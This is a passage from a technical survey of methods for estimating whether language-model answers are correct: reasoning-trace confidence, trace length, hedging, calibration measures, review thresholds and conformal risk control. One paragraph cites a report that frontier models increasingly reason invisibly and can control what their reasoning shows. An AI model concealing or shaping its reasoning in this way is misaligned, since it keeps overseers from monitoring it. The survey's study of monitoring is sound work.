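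Reasoning models raise a further problem because they write out their working, called a reasoning trace, which has usually settled the answer before the answer begins. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off and fitted a scorer that combined six signals. The weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it, which Althoubi takes to mean that a confident answer token predicts an error when reasoning is on. But each weight depends on the other five signals, so the log-probability on its own might not be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The sign did not change for Qwen3-32B.

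### Averages and the lowest-confidence stretch

Averaging token probabilities over the whole response uses more of the sequence, but most tokens in a long trace have little to do with whether the answer is right. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this average on 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset and found a mean AUROC of 0.655. Averaging over the answer's tokens alone did slightly worse, at 0.622.

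DeepConf, the method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, propose, looks for local drops in confidence instead. It first gives each position i a token confidence

C_i = −(1/k) Σ log P_i(j)

where the sum runs over the k most probable tokens. The minus sign makes a peaked distribution score high, because the runners-up then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

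DeepConf then averages C_i over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens. The trace's score can be the lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10% of these averages, or the tail confidence, which is the average of C_i over only the last 2,048 tokens.

Suppose two traces each have 20,480 tokens, or ten blocks of 2,048. In the first, token confidence stays at 15. In the second, it is 16 except in the fifth block, where it drops to 6.

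| Score | Steady trace | Trace with a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole trace | 15 | 15 |
| Lowest window | 15 | 6 |
| Lowest 10% of windows | 15 | 8.25 |
| Tail | 15 | 16 |

The overall average is identical for both traces, and the tail score even gives the one that collapsed a better rating. Only the two scores based on low windows detect the collapse. But if the collapse lasted only 100 tokens, the lowest window would still average 15.5, so the window length has to suit the length of the failure. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) shortened the window to 64 tokens for a set of shorter problems. A collapse may also be harmless if it occurs where the model corrects a mistake.

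DeepConf is normally used as a sampling-based method. Its online version generates 16 complete traces for a question and sets a confidence threshold from their lowest-confidence windows. It then generates more traces, up to 512 in all, and cuts off any whose confidence in the current window falls below the threshold. The remaining traces vote on the answer, weighted by confidence. When Fu and colleagues instead filtered 512 finished traces per question from GPT-OSS-120B, the vote among the remaining traces was 99.9% accurate on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, against 97.0% for a simple majority vote.

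Only the formulas for scoring a trace carry over to a single generation, because the threshold is set from other traces for the same question. A single-pass system would need a threshold chosen on other questions, which could reject a correct trace because a hard question may lower confidence throughout it. Fu and colleagues plot scores for 4,096 traces on each of 30 competition problems. Scores from the lowest-confidence 10% of windows and from the tail separate correct from incorrect traces better than the overall average does. With so few problems, part of that separation could reflect differences in problem difficulty. The filter also keeps some confident errors. Keeping only the 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces with the highest tail confidence lowered its accuracy on another competition, HMMT 2025, from 92.9% to 88.9%.

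A trained scorer can detect patterns that a fixed formula misses. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, gave a small neural network only the last values of C_i (up to 2,048) from the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The network ranked traces better than tail confidence did at every length they tried, on all three benchmarks, and stretches near the end were generally the most informative. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) condenses the sequence into a few features, such as its slope and how closely it follows a straight line. These features reached an AUROC of up to 0.807 across five models and two sets of mathematics and logic problems.

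### Does a long trace mean doubt or a hard question?

Counting tokens is simpler still. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) treated a longer reasoning trace as a sign of lower confidence. They tested six reasoning models, all built from Qwen2.5, on ten datasets. On average, the AUROCs of trace length and stated confidence were within about 0.03 of each other. Adding the two scores on a common scale gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons with the 32-billion-parameter models. Length was much less useful in the original Qwen2.5 models, so Devic and colleagues concluded that the signal emerges from training a model to reason.

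Althoubi's results contradict that conclusion. On MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, length had a mean AUROC of 0.872 in four reasoning models and 0.878 in four models that did not reason first. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest value. The format of the answer mattered more than whether the model reasoned first. On open-ended mathematics, AUROC was never below 0.757 and reached 0.965, while on multiple-choice questions it lay between 0.521 and 0.798. Althoubi suggests that Devic and colleagues saw little signal in the original models because response length barely varies on the knowledge questions they used.

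Length can have a high AUROC because it tracks the difficulty of the question rather than the model's doubt about its answer. Suppose a model always solves easy problems in 1,000 tokens and always fails hard ones after 5,000. Length would have a perfect AUROC, but it would not help anyone choose between two answers to the same problem. A better test is to compare traces for the same question. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which preferring the shorter traces in such a comparison improved accuracy, and Devic and colleagues report that length remained a strong signal after they adjusted for difficulty. Length therefore seems to contain some information about the attempt as well as the question. Both kinds of information are useful for choosing which answers to review, since hard questions deserve more checking anyway.

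Trace length is a crude signal of whether an answer is right. Across four benchmarks, *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. It also lengthened traces without adding anything that should change the model's certainty. Some uncertainty estimates rose and others fell, depending on how they combined token uncertainties. For instance, padding would raise a sum but could lower an average.

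Length is also a less reliable signal on some tasks than on others. For all eight of Althoubi's models, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on four other benchmarks than on MATH-500, though two of the four were multiple choice, where lucky guesses limit how well any confidence score can do. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), the direction reversed for most models, which did slightly better when they wrote more. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 for the longest.

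### Backtracking, hedging and abandoned steps

If length reflects doubt, the extra tokens should contain signs of it. The easiest way to look for these signs is to count phrases such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) used keywords to count how often models changed course on mathematics problems. One model with 49 billion parameters backtracked an average of 106 times in its correct traces and 269 times in its wrong ones. Even among traces of similar length, the correct ones had fewer backtracks in almost all cases.

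In other tests, hedges and self-corrections are much weaker signals of correctness after controlling for length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging phrases had an AUROC of 0.807. When Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for both length and question on two reasoning tasks. Wrong traces had a higher density of hedges on one task, but there was no clear difference on the other. The density of self-corrections was not significantly related to correctness on either task.

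*SELFDOUBT* avoids part of the length problem by comparing counts of hedging and explicit checking, which should both grow with length. Its score measures how much of a trace's hedging the model offsets with checking. In tests with seven models and three benchmarks, traces without any hedging were correct 96% of the time. On traces with hedging, the score did better than semantic entropy with a tenth of the computation. Accepting the unhedged traces and the highest-scoring hedged ones gave 90% accuracy while answering 71% of the questions. However, short traces have fewer chances to contain a hedge, so the 96% may partly reflect easy questions.

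Keywords cannot show whether a model returned to an idea it had dropped. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses a language model to convert the trace into a graph, mark the failed attempts and find the step where each one branched off. This requires a second model to read the whole trace, but the question doesn't need to be answered again. *ARBOR* (2026), which also tracks the state of the reasoning, found that abandoning a branch mostly wastes tokens. Traces with an abandoned branch were about as likely to be wrong as others, because the model usually reached the answer by another path or by going back. Abandoning a branch was harmful when the model had a complete, correct solution and moved away from it.

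When problems appear in a trace may also help estimate confidence. In *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests eight models on finding the best explanation for a set of observations, wrong traces contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps. Hedging and backtracking distinguished wrong traces only around the middle. A scorer that uses only the end of a trace would miss both signals.

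### Learning from repeated answers, scoring one

BASC, a method by Zollo and colleagues, uses repeated sampling only during training, so it needs just one answer to each new question. For each training question, it generates two answers and records 1 if they agree and 0 if they differ, which requires no correctness labels. One such comparison is very noisy, but averaging over many questions removes much of the noise. If 100 answers have token-probability scores close to 0.9 and the second answer agrees with the first in 63 cases, BASC changes the score for such answers to about 0.63.

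This version rescales an existing score but barely changes its ranking. Another version first trains a probe on the model's last hidden state to predict agreement. A third version uses Gemma-3-4B as a proxy encoder for models that expose only text.

The experiments used nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters and five datasets of mathematics and general questions. Each run used 400 questions for training and 600 for testing. The table gives averages over the 36 combinations. A lower calibration error is better.

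| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| BASC with token probability | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| BASC with the model's hidden state | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| BASC with a proxy encoder | 0.083 | 0.705 |
| Same procedure trained on correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among 100 samples at test time | 0.090 | 0.836 |

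BASC greatly improves calibration, but sampling still ranks answers much better. First-token confidence could match ten samples on short factual questions, but nothing here comes close to 100 samples on these models. The proxy encoder does almost as well as the model's own hidden state, so much of what BASC learns must be recoverable from the text. Some of it may be the difficulty of the question.

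BASC's mathematical guarantee covers agreement, not correctness, as Zollo and colleagues acknowledge. If a model repeats the same mistake, BASC learns to treat it as reliable. Reasoning may make repeated mistakes more common. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, turning on reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to a question would be the same, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

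### Right answers from faulty reasoning

All these scores are meant to predict whether the final answer is correct, but a correct answer can rest on false statements. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Asked whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first, a model correctly answers Kurosawa but dates his first award to 1980 instead of 1951. Earlier work found correct answers with faulty reasoning in 31% of cases on JEMHopQA, a set of Japanese questions that take two or three facts to answer.

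Ishii and colleagues prompt the model to list its evidence as short statements of subject, relation and object, and give each statement a confidence. The lowest confidence becomes the reasoning score. If the Tarantino statement scores 0.9 and the Kurosawa statement 0.3, the reasoning scores 0.3, even if confidence in the answer is 0.8. The table shows the AUROC of three scores for detecting correct answers with faulty evidence.

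| Score | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-4-Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score for a piece of evidence | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| One score for the whole chain | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The evidence scores in this table come from ten sampled responses, not one. But Ishii and colleagues also tested stated confidence, which needs only one response, and the evidence scores again did better than the answer scores. For GPT-4.1-mini, the token probabilities of each statement were better calibrated than agreement among samples.

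Some false statements receive full confidence. In a sample of 90 such statements, about half contained a number or date close to the true one, such as 1873 instead of 1871, and 38% involved a mix-up between similar people, companies or places.

### Carrying uncertainty through an agent's work

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line and reading the results. An early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it, even if the model is confident at every later step. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes RUPA, a method that carries uncertainty from each step to the steps that depend on it.

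RUPA turns the agent's record into a graph whose nodes are instructions, reasoning steps, tool calls and results. It links each new step to earlier ones that, for example, it repeats, extends or reacts to. A step's own uncertainty U comes from the entropy of its tokens, while a tool result gets a high value if the tool failed or returned nothing. The total for step t is

R_t = U_t + 0.7·G_t + 0.3·m_t

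where G_t is a weighted average of the totals at linked steps, and m_t is an average over all earlier steps that favours recent ones. Each link's weight depends on its type and shrinks by a fifth for every further step back.

Suppose a tool call three steps ago failed and had a total of 0.9, and the two steps since then have totals of 0.2. The current step reacts to the failure (a link of strength 0.85) and follows directly from the previous step (strength 0.35). Without the method's adjustments for link reliability and for drift from the original goal, the weights are 0.85 × 0.8² = 0.544 and 0.35. G is then 0.63 and m is 0.37. If the current step has an uncertainty of only 0.1, its total is still 0.65.

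Ma and colleagues tested RUPA with six open models on customer service, command-line and general research tasks. RUPA had the highest average AUROC for every model, from 0.577 to 0.861. For MiniMax-M2.7, it scored 0.718, compared with 0.694 for the best earlier agent method and 0.666 for token entropy. Replacing the links with random ones lowered the score to 0.681, so some of RUPA's performance depends on which links it uses.

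The formula also makes uncertainty grow with the number of steps. If every step has an uncertainty of 0.1, the total is 0.1 at the first step and 0.2 at the second, and it keeps growing. The score may therefore predict failure partly because failed runs are longer, and the comparison did not test this with a baseline that counts steps. In a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-27B on airline tasks, token probabilities alone had an AUROC of 0.205, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But a random score had an AUROC of 0.441 on the same tasks, which suggests that the sample was small.

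### When probabilities or reasoning are hidden

| What the provider hides | What is lost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | First-token confidence, averages, confidence windows | Trace length, hedging, backtracking, stated confidence, proxy encoders |
| Token probabilities and the reasoning trace | Hedging, backtracking and abandoned steps as well | Stated confidence, a proxy encoder that reads the final answer, and length if the provider reports a token count |

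*SELFDOUBT* points out that commercial reasoning models often provide neither logits nor the probabilities of their reasoning tokens. Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4 have public weights, but Ishii and colleagues could not calculate token-probability scores for them because the hosting service they used did not return probabilities.

Even a complete trace is of limited use if the model doesn't write out its reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A short trace without hedges might therefore come from an easy question or from a hard one that the model worked through internally, and a scorer based on length would give both the same high confidence.

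Hidden reasoning may also follow different patterns from written reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, and tracked the leading multiple-choice answer at each step. The leading answer changed and stayed changed in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. Backtracking usually accompanies errors in written traces, but in these models it more often corrected them, and the printed answer would not show that it had happened.

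## Turning a score into a probability and a decision

The scores described so far use different units, from token counts to averaged log-probabilities. Converting a score into the probability that an answer is right requires a set of answers already marked for correctness.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that no finite test can check calibration at every possible level of confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore groups answers with similar confidence into bins and averages the gaps:

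ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and confidence_b is the mean score in the bin. The Brier score needs no bins. With p for the score and y for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The table applies both to the six answers from the AUROC example, with bins 0.2 wide.

| Bin | Answers | Mean score | Accuracy | Gap | Squared errors |
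|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.30 wrong | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 wrong, 0.60 right | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25, 0.16 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.80 right | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.90 wrong, 0.95 right | 0.925 | 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.81, 0.0025 |

Weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin gives an ECE of (0.30 + 2 × 0.05 + 0.20 + 2 × 0.425) / 6 = 0.242. The squared errors add up to 1.3525, so the Brier score is 0.225. The confident error at 0.90 accounts for 60% of the Brier score.

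The ECE depends heavily on the bins. A single bin gives 0.175, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low partly cancel. Ten bins give 0.392, because each answer has a bin to itself and the gap is the distance from its score to 0 or 1. Larger samples reduce the problem, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that ECE estimates are statistically biased and that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

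The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If an answer has a chance c of being right and is given probability p, its expected score is c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, at p = c. A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Giving all six answers a probability of 0.5 would produce a score of 0.25, so the scores in the table are barely an improvement. For random guesses on four-option questions, each with a stated confidence of 25%, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a baseline of 0.1875.

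Both measures also improve when a model gets more answers right, even if it assigns confidence in the same way. Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. The first has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33, and the second has 0.10 and 0.17. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, compared pairs of models after controlling for accuracy, for example by reweighting one model's right and wrong answers to match the other's error rate. The model that had looked better calibrated was often the worse calibrated of the two.

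### Good calibration without ranking, and the reverse

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. One scorer gives every answer 0.9. Another gives each right answer 0.52 and each wrong answer 0.51.

| Scores | AUROC | ECE, ten bins | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.52 if right, 0.51 if wrong | 1 | 0.381 | 0.233 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose which answers to check, and rescaling it wouldn't change that. The other score separates right from wrong perfectly, yet it does much worse on both calibration measures. Anyone with a few labelled answers could fix this by replacing 0.52 with 1 and 0.51 with 0.

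Real scores show both patterns. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Gemma3-4B's confidence on TriviaQA ranked answers fairly well (AUROC 0.775) but was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.411). *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger mismatch for perplexity on the same dataset with Qwen3-1.7B, where AUROC was 0.710 and ECE was 0.739. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found near-constant confidence when models were asked to recommend items from a catalogue. The share of recommended items that existed in the catalogue ranged from 39.0% to 99.4% across models and catalogues, while each model's confidence hardly changed. A model could therefore look overconfident on one catalogue and underconfident on another without any change in its behaviour.

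### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling

A calibration map converts a raw score into a probability. All three common methods fit the map on labelled answers that were not used to train the scorer, and they assume future answers will come from the same distribution.

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the raw score z:

probability = σ(a·z + b)

The slope a controls how quickly confidence rises with the score, and b shifts the whole curve. Because the method fits only these two numbers, it can work with a modest calibration set. It fails when the true relationship isn't logistic. For example, accuracy might rise with the score but fall among the very highest scores if the model confidently repeats misconceptions, and no logistic curve will fit that pattern.

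Isotonic regression fits a staircase that may rise or stay level but never fall, choosing the steps that minimise squared error. For the six answers, sorted from the lowest score, the outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The wrong answer at 0.90 breaks the rising order, so the method pools it with the two right answers below it, and all three get their average:

| Raw score | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
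|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The staircase can fit any rising shape, but it also fits noise in the data. Here it gives a score of 0.95 a probability of 1 based on one answer. More data makes such overfitting less likely in the middle of the range, but the top step, which matters most for accepting answers, may still be based on only a few cases.

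Temperature scaling is for models that give a probability to each of several options. It divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. A temperature of 2 softens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The top option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Because the method fits only one number, it rarely overfits, but it can't correct an offset. For example, if a model gives each of two options 0.5, both stay at 0.5 at any temperature, even if the model's choice in such cases is right 70% of the time.

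Temperature scaling can also fail when the calibration set is small. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that if the set contains no wrong answers, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of every answer. A model that errs 2% of the time would answer 100 calibration questions without an error about 13% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never increase the model's confidence.

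Guo and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classifiers that long predate today's language models. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, isotonic regression lowered one network's ECE from 16.5% to 5.0%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which extends Platt scaling to many categories, raised the ECE to 25.5%. It has 10,100 parameters for 100 categories, and they were fitted on 5,000 images. On the text datasets, no method was clearly best.

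Better calibration may not make a score much more useful. *BAS* (2026) applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of five models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. ECE typically fell from between 60% and 90% to low single digits. For Llama-3.3-70B, the paper's own measure of how well confidence supports decisions rose from −2.97 to only 0.02. Calibration removed most of the harm from overconfidence but left the scores with little positive value.

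### Why a map cannot repair a poor ranking

Any strictly increasing map from scores to probabilities keeps every pair of answers in the same order, so it doesn't change AUROC. If a wrong answer scores 0.90 and a right one 0.60, the wrong answer will still get the higher probability.

Isotonic regression comes close to being an exception because it can map different scores to the same probability. In the example above, it ties the wrong answer at 0.90 with the right answers at 0.60 and 0.80. This turns two wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which count half, so AUROC on these six answers rises from 0.778 to 0.889. Isotonic regression still cannot rank either of those right answers above the wrong one.

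A decreasing map from score to probability can help when answers with higher scores are less likely to be correct, as happened with the embedding scorer in *Trust in One Round* on SciFact. Platt scaling could fit a negative slope and reverse the order, whereas isotonic regression would map most of the scores to a single value. The reversal is useful only if higher scores continue to indicate less accurate answers.

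Temperature scaling can change which of two questions has the higher top probability, because each rescaled probability depends on the probabilities of all the options. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 0. At a temperature of 2, the top probability of the first question drops to 0.46 while the second stays at 0.5. The AUROC of MSP can therefore move a little in either direction, but the temperature is not fitted to improve it.

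Calibrating a weak score mostly moves every answer's probability towards the average accuracy. Suppose 90% of answers are right, and the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same variance. With an AUROC of 0.573, which Structural Confidence reached on FEVER, the calibrated probabilities of nearly all right answers lie between 0.84 and 0.94. With an AUROC of 0.90, they lie between 0.41 and 0.9997.

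### Reviewing 1,000 answers

The same normal model shows what these differences mean for a reviewer. A system has 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and it must send enough of them to review to catch 95 of the wrong ones. If the average right answer scores d standard deviations above the average wrong answer, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.90 requires d = 1.81. To catch 95% of the wrong answers, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above their average. The share of right answers that fall below it is Φ(1.645 − 1.81) = 0.433, or 390 of the 900. The reviewer therefore receives 95 + 390 = 485 answers, and the system accepts the other 515, of which 5 are wrong.

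| AUROC | d | Right answers reviewed | Total reviewed | Accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 855 | 950 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.573 | 0.26 | 825 | 920 | 80 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 680 | 775 | 225 | 2.2% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 390 | 485 | 515 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 45 | 140 | 860 | 0.6% |

With an AUROC of 0.573, the reviewer checks 30 fewer answers than when choosing at random. Even at 0.90, which few methods reach outside their best datasets, the reviewer still has to check almost half the answers. Every row has 5 missed errors, but the error rate among accepted answers falls with a better score because many more right answers are accepted.

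AUROC alone does not determine these numbers, however. Suppose 80 of the 100 wrong answers score below every right answer, while the other 20 are confident errors, scattered among the right answers as if at random. AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, as before. But catching 95 wrong answers now means catching 15 of the 20 confident errors, which requires reviewing three-quarters of the right answers too. The number of reviews rises from 485 to 770. If the target were only 80 wrong answers, this score would require 80 reviews instead of about 230. A buyer comparing two systems should therefore look at the error rate at the intended threshold.

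### A threshold from the cost of an error and a review

Choosing to catch 95% of errors is arbitrary. A threshold can instead follow from costs. Let p be the calibrated probability that an answer is right, E the cost of a wrong answer that gets through, and R the cost of a review. Accepting the answer costs (1 − p)·E on average, and reviewing it costs R, so accepting is cheaper when

p > 1 − R/E

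If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 0.95. If an error costs $1,000, it is 0.995. If an error costs less than a review, the threshold is negative and the system should accept every answer.

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share q, a review prevents less harm, and the threshold becomes 1 − R/(qE). If reviewers catch half the errors, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.90. Fewer answers are then worth reviewing, though poor reviewing may also be a reason not to use the system.

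The table applies the $5 and $100 costs to the 1,000 answers, with perfect calibration, normal scores and perfect reviewers.

| Policy | Reviewed | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 | $10,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 |
| AUROC 0.573, threshold 0.95 | 997 | 0.1 | $4,999 |
| AUROC 0.90, threshold 0.95 | 370 | 9 | $2,790 |

The weaker score saves about one dollar. Hardly any of its calibrated probabilities exceed 0.95, so the system sends nearly everything to review. This score would have some value if the costs put the threshold near 0.9, in the middle of its range. The stronger score cuts the cost 44% by letting through 9 errors instead of the 5 in the previous example, since the reviews needed to catch the last few would cost more than the errors themselves.

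A threshold based on costs requires calibrated probabilities. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a review costs $5, the system should accept only answers with more than a 95% chance of being right. If an overconfident scorer gives 0.97 to answers that are right 85% of the time, the system accepts them at an expected cost of $15 each to avoid a $5 review. Choosing the threshold directly from labelled answers removes the need for calibration but has to be repeated whenever the costs change.

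### Conformal prediction and risk control

A threshold may have worked on past answers by luck. Conformal methods add a margin to account for this and give a mathematical guarantee that doesn't require scores to be calibrated or follow any particular distribution.

The original method, conformal prediction, produces a set of candidate answers. Suppose 99 calibration questions have known answers, and a program records how badly each correct answer fits the model's predictions, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. The program takes the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers as a cutoff. For a new question, it keeps every candidate whose misfit is no larger than the cutoff. If the new question resembles the old ones, the misfit of its correct answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the sorted list, so the set contains the correct answer at least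 90% of the time.

If the score is poor, the sets must be larger to meet this guarantee. A set containing both KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D satisfies it, but a doctor still doesn't know which one sotorasib targets. The guarantee also applies to the error rate over all questions, not over only the ones a system answers. Suppose the sets miss the correct answer for 100 of 1,000 questions, and the system answers only the 400 questions with a single candidate. If all 100 misses are among those 400, a quarter of its answers are wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that such methods do not in general control the error rate among accepted answers.

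Risk-control methods address that rate directly. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a procedure that starts from a strict threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step, the program computes the error rate among accepted calibration answers and adds a margin:

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. It stops as soon as the bound exceeds the target α and keeps the last threshold that passed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among accepted answers is then no higher than α. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order is important, because picking the best of many would give luck more chances. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims made by vision-language models, tests many thresholds and pays for it. Its individual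 tests aim for 10%, but its guarantee across all of them is 17%.

Some targets are out of reach of any method that answers most questions. If a share μ of answers is wrong, Kotte shows that a system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them to bring the error rate down to α. For μ = 0.10 and α = 0.01, this is 9.1%. A perfect score would therefore withhold 91 of the 1,000 answers above, all of them wrong, whereas the score with an AUROC of 0.90 withheld 485. Most of the reviews come from imperfect ranking. On Natural Questions, where the models Kotte tested were wrong about 80% of the time, a 10% target means withholding at least 78% of answers, however good the score.

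Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, covering tasks such as question answering and extracting names from text. At strict targets, the procedure above certified a threshold for only 51 of them, and a more efficient bound raised this to 80. Combining several scores with logistic regression improved AUROC only slightly and did not increase the number of certified thresholds.

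### What the guarantee covers

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. The assumption fails when a hospital's patients change or a provider updates its model. Kotte applied thresholds certified on one dataset to another where the models' overall error rate exceeded the target. In 14 of 16 cases, the error rate among accepted answers also exceeded the target. Zollo and colleagues note that BASC's guarantee no longer holds if the test questions differ in distribution from the calibration questions.

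Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. Suppose a system has accepted 1,000 answers, 950 about common diseases with an error rate of 0.5% and 50 about rare diseases with an error rate of 10%. The expected number of errors is 4.75 + 5 = 9.75, so the overall error rate is about 0.98%, which meets a 1% target. But the error rate for patients with rare diseases is ten times that target. Each group can have its own threshold and guarantee, but only if someone has defined the group and has enough labelled cases from it. No guarantee of this kind applies to an individual patient, because that patient's answer is either right or wrong.

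### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a team checks n accepted answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99ⁿ. The team can rule out a rate of 1% or more, at 95% confidence, once that chance falls below 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

So it takes 299 accepted answers without a single error. If the check finds errors, the number grows.

| Errors found | Accepted answers needed to bound the error rate below 1% |
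|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Only accepted answers count toward the 299. The score with an AUROC of 0.90 accepts about half of all answers, so reaching that number takes about 580 questions. The rare-disease group above makes up 5% of accepted answers, so checking it to the same standard would take about 6,000 accepted answers, or deliberately collecting more cases of that kind. The answers must also be ones that were not used to set the threshold. If a team moves its threshold until no errors remain among the 299, it learns little about whether later accepted answers will be correct.

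A system needs an error rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing. The score with an AUROC of 0.90 left an error rate of 0.97%, just under the 1% target. A system with that error rate would give 299 answers without an error only about 5% of the time, compared with 74% for a system with an error rate of 0.1%.

The formula with the square root requires far more accepted answers because it allows for losses of any size between 0 and 1. With no errors, certifying a target of 1% at δ = 0.05 takes about 18,400 accepted answers with this formula, but only 299 with the exact calculation, which applies when answers are simply right or wrong. A team that can't certify a target should therefore first check which bound it is using.

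### When the share of wrong answers changes

A well-calibrated score can lose its calibration even if it still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 answers are now wrong, perhaps because users have begun to ask harder questions, but the distribution of scores within each group, right and wrong, stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift. AUROC does not change, because it compares right answers with wrong ones in pairs, regardless of how many there are of each.

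With the earlier threshold and an AUROC of 0.90, the system still rejects 95% of wrong answers, but it now accepts 15 wrong answers instead of 5, and 397 right answers instead of 510. The error rate among accepted answers rises from 1.0% to 3.6%, although neither the scorer nor the threshold has changed.

Bayes' theorem gives the correction. If p is the old calibrated probability, its odds are p / (1 − p), and

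new odds = old odds × (new ratio of right to wrong) / (old ratio of right to wrong)

Here the ratio falls from 9 to 7/3, so all odds shrink by a factor of 0.259.

| Probability when 10% are wrong | Probability when 30% are wrong |
|---|---|
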